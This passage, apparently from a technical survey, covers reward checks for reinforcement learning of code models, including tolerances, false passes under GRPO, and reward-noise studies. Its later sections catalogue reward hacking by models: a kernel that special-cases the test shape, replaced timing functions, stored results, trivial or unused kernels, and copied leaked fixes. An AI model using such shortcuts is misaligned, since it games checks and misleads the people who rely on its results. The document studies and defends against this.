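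A comparison that is too literal therefore causes false fails, and one that forgets a condition causes false passes. If the coin task asks for the coins themselves, the function has to check three things:

- Every coin the candidate uses is in the set. Otherwise the candidate could pay 6 with a single coin of 6.
- The coins add up to the amount. Otherwise it could pay nothing.
- There are no more coins than in the reference's answer. Otherwise the greedy program passes.

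Missing comparison functions may explain some of the false fails in existing datasets. The tests in TACO, which has no such functions, rejected a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs. The tests by He and colleagues, which include them, rejected 3.5%. But a model also writes these comparison functions, and an error in one affects every program for that problem.

If a problem has several right answers and there is no evidence from a special checker, *Solvita* discards the tests and tries again with another kind of reference. Liang and colleagues used only problems with exact outputs. Both methods reduce the number of wrong verdicts, but if a trainer leaves out problems with several right answers, the model gets no practice on them.

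### Numerical tolerance

Two correct programs that calculate with fractions often produce slightly different results. One AtCoder problem asks for T divided by X and allows an error of 0.001. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B printed the result to ten decimal places and passed the official tests, but failed TACO's tests because they compared the outputs as text. The comparison function by He and colleagues accepts an answer if its absolute or relative error is at most 0.001.

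This rule suits the division problem, but it can be much too loose for other problems. Suppose the correct output of a reliability tool like Galileo is a failure probability of 0.0004. A program that always answers 0 would pass, because it is off by less than 0.001. A limit on the relative error would catch it, since an answer of 0 is 100% too low. But if the right answer is 0, a purely relative limit rejects even a tiny rounding error. The tester has to choose limits that suit the size of the answers.

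A strict tolerance is more practical on small inputs, because little rounding error builds up. A loose tolerance can hide faults, such as the loop that skipped half of its numbers and still stayed within tolerance, and can let a program gain speed by calculating less precisely.

Tolerances inside the programs can also cause errors. In an earlier experiment with the missile problem, rounding differences had made it look as if some versions had failed, so Knight and Leveson gave all the students a function that compares numbers with limited precision. Four of the 27 used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The cosine hardly changes for small angles. For example, the cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005. A function that ignores differences below one in a million would treat these cosines as equal but the angles as different. This mistake caused between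 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs.

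## What false passes do to training

A reward that depends only on passing does not favour correct programs over false passes. In a group of eight with two correct programs, two false passes and four failures, GRPO gives all four passing programs an adjusted score, called the advantage, of +1 and each failure −1.

If no program in the group is correct but some pass the check, training favours only wrong programs. With two false passes and six failures, each false pass gets an advantage of +1.73. This is most likely on hard problems, where the model seldom finds a correct solution.

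Suppose the reward also includes a speed bonus. The correct programs get 1.2, and the false passes get 1.6 because they skip part of the work. With four failures at 0, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantage is 0.70 for a correct program and 1.26 for a false pass, so training reinforces false passes more strongly than correct programs.

| Programs in the group | Reward for | Correct | False pass | Failure |
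|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 false passes, 4 failures | passing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 false passes, 6 failures | passing | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 2 false passes, 4 failures | passing and speed | +0.70 | +1.26 | −0.98 |
| 4 correct, 4 false passes | passing | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 correct, 4 false passes | passing and speed | −1 | +1 | – |

In the last two rows, all eight programs pass. The model learns nothing from this group without a speed bonus, and with one, training discourages the correct programs. The size of the bonus hardly matters here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the correct programs earned 1.20 and the false passes 1.21, the advantages would still be −1 and +1.

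### Repeated errors and random errors

If a check with fixed tests accepts a wrong program once, it accepts that program every time. Drawing new random inputs for each program helps only if some input within the scope reveals the fault. With amounts up to 6 and ten random inputs, the greedy coin program receives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 1 for a correct program. With amounts up to 5, the greedy program also receives 1, however often the tester draws new inputs.

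Many studies of faulty rewards use random noise, which reverses verdicts by chance. Persistent errors, where the check accepts the same wrong programs every time, can affect training differently even at the same error rate. Suppose the check accepts 20% of a model's wrong programs. If the errors are random, every wrong program receives an average reward of 0.2, so switching from one kind to another doesn't raise the reward. If the errors are persistent, the accepted 20% might all be greedy programs, which receive 1 each time while other wrong programs receive 0. The model can then increase its reward by writing more greedy programs, which raises the error rate above 20%.

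Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random noise does to GRPO. On average, a correct program earns the share of correct programs that the check accepts (the true-positive rate, TPR), and a wrong program earns the share of wrong programs that it accepts (the false-positive rate, FPR). The average gap between their advantages is

(TPR − FPR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If TPR − FPR is positive, the model improves. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The theory also predicts that noise only slows training down, so that a model trained for long enough ends up equally good with or without it.

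They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight programs and reversed verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | TPR − FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
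| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In every row, the change is in the direction the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

In the two rows with a difference of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that wrong programs disappear faster when there are no false fails. A more likely explanation is the low share of correct programs at the start. If the check accepts 70% of wrong programs and no correct ones are rejected, it accepts 74% of all programs at first, and only 17% of those are correct. If it rejects 70% of correct programs and all wrong ones, it accepts only 4% of all programs, but all of those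 are correct.

Rad and colleagues' equations also describe competition among methods that always earn the full reward. The method the model uses most often at the start gradually displaces the others, because training reinforces it more often. They apply this to competing correct methods, but the same equation holds for a wrong method that the check always accepts. Suppose 40% of the accepted programs use a wrong greedy method, 35% use one correct method and 25% use another. The equation predicts that the greedy method will take over, even though most of the accepted programs are correct at the start.

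### How much random noise a model tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of random noise on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens to 20% of groups, those groups push the model in the wrong direction and cancel the push from another 20%, leaving 60% of the usual push on average.

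With correct rewards, Qwen3 8B averaged 89.0% on the validation problems, where the score is roughly the share of tests passed. With rewards reversed in up to 20% of groups, the average stayed within one point of this, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues write that their results do not establish a general threshold, although Zhang and other authors cite the work for a tolerance of 15%.

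Noise that affected individual programs did more damage than noise that affected whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores were 85% to 86% with individual noise, compared with about 89% with group noise and 90% without noise. Reversing one program's results changes its rank within the group, so a wrong program can end up above a correct one. Each figure for individual noise comes from only two runs.

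Instead of running the tests, Plesner and colleagues also had a language model predict whether each one would pass. Such a judge can repeat the same mistake on the same kind of program. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's reward kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment doesn't show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline.

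### When the model can learn to trigger an error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built persistent errors into a check. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With a correct check, the share of problems the models solved rose from about 20% to about 90%.

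One faulty check accepted any answer within a set relative distance of the right one, much like a numerical tolerance that is too loose. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass. After that, almost every answer earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off well below what it reached with a correct check.

Egashira and colleagues then made the check stricter by halving the accepted range, so that it included only answers above the right one or only answers below it. The stricter check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the model to aim too high or too low. Someone choosing between the two checks by their error rates before training would have picked the worse one.

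Other faulty checks accepted any answer that contained a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in rewards, reports that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Final accuracy with a correct check was 85.6%.

The models' answers show why the two words had such different effects. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then mostly calculated as before. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a Python program and, because it couldn't run code, made up the output, which was usually wrong.

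Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and found that two properties mattered:

- how often the model already used the phrase before training
- whether answers with the phrase were more or less likely to be right than other answers to the same problem.

Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while those that went with right answers led to a plateau, because the model earned full reward without improving further. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers became even rarer during training and did no harm.

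False fails were much less damaging, even in an extreme case where the check rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Using a correct check on some training steps helped, but how often it was needed depended on the error. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", every second step had to use the correct check. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

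### Training on three tests per task

Egashira and colleagues planted artificial errors in a task other than programming. Zhang studied false passes that arise naturally from weak tests, and preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the criteria for judging the main result before the data existed.

Two sets of training runs differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One used the original MBPP tests, with an average of 3.1 per task. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, with an average of 105.4 per task. Both sets trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computation. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, with groups of eight programs.

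Zhang then tested all the trained models on 292 other tasks, always with extra tests. The models trained on the larger test sets solved 0.20 percentage points more. The upper bound on this gap, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Results for two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, were also within this limit.

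The bound rules out large damage in absolute terms, but the experiment could not have shown much damage because training improved the model so little. Both sets of runs gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement.

The training reward, by contrast, was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones, although the resulting models were about equally good. A trainer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model trained on the original tests.

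About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such cases in the main model's runs, using written rules approved by a person, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. The uncertainty is wide (36% to 61%) because many of the cases come from the same few tasks. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The estimated share of wrong programs fell from 68.8% as the review found more faulty tests. For the other two models, the confirmed shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

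The larger test sets produced some false fails, so the experiment compares two imperfect rewards with different errors.

### Why the false passes did not increase

During the 400 steps, the share of false passes among the rewarded programs barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 steps, with three runs for each kind of test, and again found no growth. The test for growth could detect an increase of about 0.4 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek-Coder, but it could easily have missed a rise of four points over the whole run for Llama.

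The weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made before training. On 11 tasks with persistent false passes, Zhang sampled programs from the models before training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For nine of the tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training.

This also made the false passes predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Among the 77 tasks with any such failures, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% for the remaining tasks. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false passes. A trainer can therefore find many of the tasks with weak tests from a small sample of programs, as long as a stronger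 set of tests is available for comparison.

The equal advantages in the group of eight help explain why the share stayed flat. When correct programs and false passes appear together, training encourages both equally. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false pass, so training encouraged only wrong code. Rad and colleagues' reasoning implies that false passes should eventually take over on tasks where they are the most common kind of accepted program. Zhang saw little sign of this on individual tasks, though 400 or 800 steps may be too few for it to show.

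### Errors that work on one problem or on all of them

Gupta and Joshi argue that the results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the reward on every problem, so the model could learn one habit and use it everywhere. The false passes in MBPP depended on gaps in the tests for particular tasks, so there was no obvious common habit to learn. Even on the task with the most confirmed false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different.

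Training with wrong reference answers partly supports this explanation. Such an error is persistent, but it affects only one problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most models did about as well as with correct ones. At higher rates the results varied widely. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama got clearly worse at 50%.

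*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. Training on wrong answers gave clearly worse results than training on correct ones, and five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy began to fall after 400 steps. But according to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss was only 1.5 points when 10% of answers were wrong, compared with 9.8 points when all were wrong. The two papers therefore disagree less at low error rates than their conclusions suggest.

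The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few train models with more than 32 billion parameters. Zhang's models are far smaller still. A stronger model might pick up a common pattern in errors that a weaker model treats as unrelated.

Zhang's result also doesn't apply directly to a small-case reference check. The experiment used few tests but didn't restrict them to small inputs. A small-case check can run thousands of inputs, which would catch many of the errors that three tests miss, but it still accepts programs that fail only on large inputs. Most MBPP exercises are also simple enough that they don't need an efficient algorithm.

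Some false passes of a small-case check, such as the greedy coin program, are specific to one problem. But if the check has no speed test, the obvious slow program is a false pass on almost every problem. It is also easier to write than an efficient program. In the *ALGO* experiment on LeetCode problems, ChatGPT's straightforward programs were correct more than twice as often as its efficient ones, so a model with those success rates would more than double its reward by ignoring efficiency. Training would then probably make the model write slow programs everywhere, which is closer to the "python" experiment than to Zhang's. None of these studies tested this directly.

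### Training with stronger tests

He et al. compared rewards from their own tests with rewards from weaker ones. Their tests include large inputs, so this comparison bears more directly on input size. The model solved 39.4% of 105 competition problems at the first attempt after training with the stronger tests, and 37.0% after training with the weaker ones.

He and colleagues conclude that better tests lead to better models. Their result points in that direction, but a gap of 2.4 points on 105 problems is only two or three problems, and chance could easily produce it. The gap is also small given how much more precise their tests are. The two sets of tests differ in more than input size, so even a reliable gap would not show how much of the benefit came from the large inputs.

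Neither this experiment nor Zhang's found a large effect on the model's ability. For a reward that depends only on passing, false passes of this kind seem to waste some of the training without ruining it, at least for small models and short runs.

### Adding a reward for speed

False passes are a greater risk when the reward also depends on speed, since a program that skips necessary work can then get a higher reward than a correct one. Chambon and colleagues at Meta trained models to write fast programs for competition problems and found that simply adding running time to the reward did not work well.

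The first obstacle was that small tests finish too quickly to time reliably. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95% took less than 0.145 seconds. A random delay of 30 milliseconds changes the average time by about a third. When the researchers ran the same code repeatedly on the machines used for training, its rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentile points.

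GRPO amplifies timing noise. If all eight programs in a group are correct and equally fast, their rewards differ only because of random delays. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages of normal size, so the model learns from noise.

Small inputs also hide differences in speed. A program that compares all pairs of ten items makes 45 comparisons, and a faster method may need about 30, but starting the program takes far longer than either set of comparisons.

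Chambon and colleagues therefore generated 352,740 additional tests with large inputs and ran them on separate machines to reduce random delays. They considered a problem suitable for speed rewards if the running times of correct human solutions varied enough. At most 3.8% of the problems met this condition with the original tests, compared with up to 48.2% with the large tests.

Even with better timing, a simple speed reward was not safe. Directly rewarding short running times raised the share of problems solved both correctly and faster than the typical human solution by 15%, but lowered the share solved correctly at any speed by 2% to 4%. With the original tests, which gave less reliable timings, a simple speed reward changed correctness by between −1% and +3% and barely improved speed.

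This can happen when wrong programs receive credit for being fast. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail the correctness tests, but the trainer adds a speed bonus anyway. Four stop early and earn 0.9, while the other four attempt the full calculation and earn 0.1. The advantages are then +1 for stopping early and −1 for attempting the calculation. On hard problems, where whole groups often fail, this teaches the model to stop early.

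A gate solves this problem by giving a speed bonus only to programs that pass all the correctness tests. In the example, all eight programs would then earn 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group. Chambon and colleagues got much better results by using separate tests for correctness and speed and choosing rewards that protect correctness. They counted a problem as solved if the program was correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. Their largest model, CWM 32B, solved 50.4% at the first attempt, compared with 30.7% after training for correctness alone. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose from 18.0% to 31.3%. Neither model became less likely to write correct programs.

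But a gate stops only the wrong programs that the correctness tests detect. If a false pass is faster than a correct program, it earns a larger bonus, as in the group that earned 1.2 and 1.6. Chambon and colleagues could limit this because they also had expected answers for the large inputs, taken from human submissions. A slow reference can't supply those answers. If the large inputs are used only to measure time, a program could solve small inputs correctly, print anything on large ones, and earn the highest speed bonus in its group.

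## Programs that exploit the check

The tool that Marinov and colleagues used planted faults by swapping operators and variables without regard to the test inputs, so a faulty mutant passed only if the tests happened to miss its fault. A program optimised against a check can be wrong in exactly the cases the check doesn't cover. A 95% kill rate for mutants therefore can't be used to estimate the share of such programs that the check would catch, which could be zero.

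An extreme case is a program for the coin task that stores the right answers to all 48 small inputs and returns 0 for everything else. It passes an exhaustive check of those inputs but is wrong on every larger amount. The statistical guarantee for random tests doesn't cover such programs either, because it assumes that the program doesn't depend on which tests the tester drew. A program that stores the answers to 300 fixed tests passes them all and can fail on every other input.

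If one program in a group earns a high reward through a gap in the check, GRPO makes similar programs more likely, even if the model didn't plan to exploit the gap.

### A kernel that looked for the test input

The best-documented exploits come from GPU kernels, the programs that run a neural network's calculations on graphics processors. Training usually rewards a kernel if its output matches that of a reference implementation and it runs faster. The reference is ordinary code in the PyTorch library, which also runs on graphics processors, so it can handle full-size inputs. Many of these checks use only a few inputs of a fixed shape (number of rows and columns), and these inputs can be huge.

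KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel problems, mostly fills its test inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined the kernels that seven leading models wrote for these problems. One problem asks for a fast version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The test input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and none of its about 1.6 billion numbers is negative.

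The prompt includes the code that generates this input, which shows the input's shape and range. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input unchanged if it has exactly this shape. The check accepted the output and measured a 374-fold speedup, the largest in the benchmark.

For every other shape, the program runs a proper ReLU kernel. It is therefore correct on all small inputs, including those with negative numbers, and would pass a small-case reference check. It would almost certainly pass tests with many random shapes too. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by keeping the shape and reversing the sign of every number.

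They did the same for all 250 problems, running each kernel on the original numbers and on those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. For 35 of the problems, at least one model had written a kernel that passed on the original numbers but failed on another version.

Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes, so the count of 35 problems overstates how common deliberate-looking shortcuts were. One kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is mathematically correct but can lose most of its significant digits when the two quantities are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original numbers and 0.236 on the larger ones.

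Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed. Engineers routinely write kernels for a single shape, which can make them faster because the compiler knows in advance how often each loop will run. With fixed shapes, the tests accept a program that works only for the tested shape. That is reasonable for a kernel whose users always need the same shape, but it would defeat the purpose of a small-case check, where the tested sizes stand in for much larger ones.

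### Memorised answers and hidden inputs

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, lists several ways to exploit a reward, including treating test inputs specially, altering the tests, and exiting early while signalling success. Memorising answers is easiest when the model can read the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo to repair software and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them. These attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The rate may be lower because hidden tests caught some of the overfitted programs, but the model may also have overfitted more often on hard tasks, where it would have failed anyway.

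Testing each program on fresh hidden inputs prevents memorisation only if there are too many possible inputs to store. The coin task has 48, so a program can store the answer to every input the tester could draw.

With a larger scope, a program can calculate the answers instead of storing them, for example by searching exhaustively on small inputs and guessing on larger ones. Drawing a million fresh inputs would not help, because such a program is right on every input the reference can handle. Keeping the size limit secret would help little, because a program that searches exhaustively whenever that is fast enough can solve much the same inputs as the reference.

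The ReLU program also branched on input size, but in the opposite direction, doing the real calculation at every size except the tested one. None of the kernel studies measures how often a model trained on small inputs learns to guess on large ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried hiding information from the model instead. Their stricter tests left 453 kernels that were faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each, and both flagged the same six. The researchers judged two of these legitimate and the other four exploits. They then removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts for the four affected problems and had the models write new kernels, and none of the exploits came back.

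Four problems are too few to show that this works in general. More than four wrong programs also survived, even if most of them were not exploits. One of the two judges flagged another eight kernels, and the researchers found that these used incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance.

### Exploits of the comparison

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, provides a larger collection of exploits. It has 235 problems, most with about 16 inputs of different shapes, so a program can't rely on a single shape. AI agents worked on the problems in rounds, received correctness and speed results for their submissions, and could build on valid programs from earlier rounds. The evaluation system rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits.

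| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Part of the check it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% | Comparison |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | Timing |
| Moved work to where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% | Timing |
| Returned a stored result from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% | Inputs and timing |
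| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly timing |

The table covers only what the system detected, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if some of the rejected programs were legitimate.

The most common type is calculating with 16 binary digits instead of 32. This is faster, and the results can still fall within the tolerance, so it can be hard to say whether it is an exploit. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the result meets a tight tolerance. For most problems they set the tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much error to expect, and adding a margin of 25%.

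A tighter tolerance rejects more exploits but also more correct programs. When Zhang and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems solved fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 96% to 72% for Kimi K2.6. They attribute the drop largely to legitimate rounding differences, which arise because a parallel program adds numbers in a different order from the reference.

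Averaging can hide much larger errors. In one problem, the input is a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, plus a list of labels, each 1 or −1. The reference multiplies every number by its column's label, subtracts the result from 1, replaces anything negative with 0 and averages the whole table. A kernel written by Kimi K2.6 used the row's label instead. The table holds more than a billion random numbers, so the two averages typically differ by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance, and the kernel passed all four versions of the test.

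A tiny input exposes the mistake. For a table with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) and labels 1 and −1, the right answer is 1.1, but the faulty kernel returns 1.0. Zhang and colleagues count this kernel among the four exploits, although it could equally be an ordinary indexing mistake. Either way, a small-case check would have caught the error that a test on a billion numbers missed.

### Exploits of the timing

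About 40% of the programs rejected in SOL-ExecBench interfered with the timing. These programs can return the right answer whenever the check compares outputs, so better test inputs don't expose them. Lin and colleagues instead protect the test system by verifying that nothing has replaced the timing functions, waiting for all hidden work to finish, and giving each timed run a fresh copy of its inputs at a new memory address, which makes stored results harder to reuse.

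Some of these rules also restrict legitimate programs. The system forbids a standard way of running several tasks on the processor at once, because agents had used it to hide work from the timer. The researchers accept this restriction because they expect most large kernels to gain little from the technique.

A program can also exploit the test inputs to run faster while still giving correct answers. In another of the four exploits in KernelBench-Verified, GPT-5.5's kernel multiplies a long row of numbers and records the product after each step. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 steps and turns into 0. The kernel then stops and leaves zeros in the remaining places. The output is correct for all finite inputs, because 0 times any finite number is 0. But the measured 4.3-fold speedup depends on the product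 reaching 0 early, and with numbers close to 1 the kernel would have to compute far more of the steps.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard KernelBench test runs PyTorch in a slower mode than many users would choose. With the faster mode and the extra tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that combine several operations, nearly all of the drop came from switching the baseline and only a little from rejecting wrong kernels.

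Capping the reward for speed limits the reward a program can get by exploiting the check. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 plus the speedup for each correct kernel, and capped the speedup at 3. Under this rule, the ReLU program would get a reward of 4 instead of 375. A legitimate kernel with a speedup of 1.2 would get only 2.2, so the cap reduces the incentive to exploit the check but doesn't remove it.

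Unlike anyone who uses a slow reference, kernel testers can check the output of the timed run itself, because their reference can handle the large inputs used for timing.

### Getting the answer from the reference

A program can also match the reference by using the reference's own code. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for graphics processors. They describe six ways in which programs avoided the task:

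- The program calls PyTorch's existing routine and has no kernel of its own.
- It calls the routine and passes the result through a kernel that only copies it.
- It adds a kernel that changes nothing, for example by adding 0 or multiplying by 1.
- Its kernel does some work, but the program ignores the result.
- Its kernel sits in a branch that never runs.
- It defines a kernel and never calls it.

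Most of these programs return the right answer without doing the required work, so they aren't false passes in the usual sense, and comparing outputs can't detect them however many inputs the tester uses. The reward in this study was 0 for a wrong answer and 1/(1 + e^−(s − 0.8)) for a correct one, where s is the speed relative to PyTorch's compiler. Before training, GPT-5's correct kernels had an average s of 0.73, which would earn 0.48. A program that called an existing routine as fast as the baseline (s = 1) would earn 0.55 without any new kernel.

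When a program is checked against a slow reference on small inputs, the equivalent exploit is to submit the reference itself. A speed test on large inputs easily catches this, but it works less well for kernels because the PyTorch routine is already fast.

In software repair, models can exploit the check by copying a finished solution. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training AI agents on mixed tasks, reports that models recovered fixes from a project's version history or copied working code from leftover files, both in training and on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, calls leaked solutions a recurring failure in repair tasks and notes that building a project with the fix applied can leave traces of the fix.

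The Maco-RL team removed the revealing history, build files and duplicate code, and restored protected test files so that agents couldn't affect the verdict by editing them. A small-case check needs similar protection. A candidate that calls the reference or reads its stored outputs will agree with it on every small input without solving the problem. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference outputs separately and run each submission in its own process, which also prevents one submission from affecting the next.

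### Filters and judges

Tehrani and colleagues used two defences against programs without a useful kernel. The first follows every name in the code from the program's starting point and sets the reward to 0 if it reaches no kernel. This catches a program that only calls the existing routine or never mentions its own kernel. It doesn't catch a kernel that copies its input, adds 0, produces an unused result or sits in a branch that never runs, because the program still refers to the kernel by name.

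For those cases the researchers used GPT-5 as a judge, giving it a list of known exploits and the option to report any kind not on the list. The judge can recognise tricks that a simple rule misses, but it is the same model they were training, so it may overlook the same things.

The AutoTriton system gave no reward to code without the line that declares a Triton kernel. Models learned to include the line without calling the kernel, and about 10% of the released model's kernels for single operations still exploited the reward in this or a similar way. Liu and colleagues later used a filter that records which kernels run and marks a program as wrong if none does.

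An 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 training steps without the filter, but kept improving for much longer with it. Liu and colleagues applied the filter when they evaluated both versions, so the exploits it detected didn't count toward either score. In the run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of exploits on one set of problems fell from about 20% to 3%. If these figures come from the filter, they leave out any exploits it can't detect.

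A program can satisfy this filter by running one trivial kernel. In one example, the model replaced only a small summation, which took 0.014% of the processor time, and left everything else to PyTorch. Such programs produce correct results and technically follow the rules, but they hardly speed anything up. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation, and they changed the reward to include the share of processor time spent in the model's own kernels.

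This could have created a new exploit, because a needlessly slow kernel takes up a larger share of the running time. Let R be the reference's running time, g the time spent in the model's kernels and o the time spent on everything else. The speedup is R/(o + g) and the share is g/(o + g), so their sum is (R + g)/(o + g), which falls as g grows if o is smaller than R. A slower kernel therefore raises the reward only if the rest of the program is already slower than the whole reference, or if the speedup is above the cap of 3, so the program can slow down without lowering its capped speedup. Liu and colleagues also discarded most training samples with a low share.

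Another option is to test kernels in a complete system. For *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real changes to AI frameworks and measured how each new kernel affected the accuracy and speed of an entire model. They argue that exploits are harder here because a better score requires a faster system that still works. The ReLU program would probably fail such a test because the data in real neural networks usually include negative numbers.

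The models' kernels preserved accuracy in only 47.7% of cases, so the tests catch many faults. However, Huang and colleagues rely on reasoning to argue that the tests prevent exploits, and a kernel with small or rare errors could leave the measured accuracy unchanged. Running a whole model for every candidate would also make training require much more compute.

### Does exploitation grow with capability?

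The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because the model eventually finds ways around it. The main evidence comes from training Qwen-Turbo on software repair with and without a monitor. The monitor read the record of each attempt, including the commands and files used, and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. AI agents regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

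The table gives the results in percent, averaged over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would choose the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the pass rate stayed high, but the share of passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply towards the end.

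The improvement with the monitor is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it. The same kind of monitor both penalised shortcuts in training and counted them afterwards, so a model that learned to hide its shortcuts would also score well. On the other hand, some attempts with a detected shortcut may have produced correct fixes, which the first row leaves out.

The experiment also doesn't separate capability from practice. Later in training, the model was better at programming, but it had also been rewarded by this check for longer. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models of different strength against the same check for the same length of time.

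Rajan's audit compares ability more directly. The newer of the two Claude models found wrong patches that pass the tests for more than twice the share of tasks that the older one did. A stronger model can therefore find more exploits when it looks for them, but the audit doesn't measure how often either model would use one unprompted.

Other results don't show a steady rise. False passes barely increased in the small models trained on three tests per task. In Dr. Kernel, exploits became rarer as the model improved, because the filter had removed the reward for them. In KernelBench-Verified, the four exploits that passed the stricter tests came from four different models, including weaker ones, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

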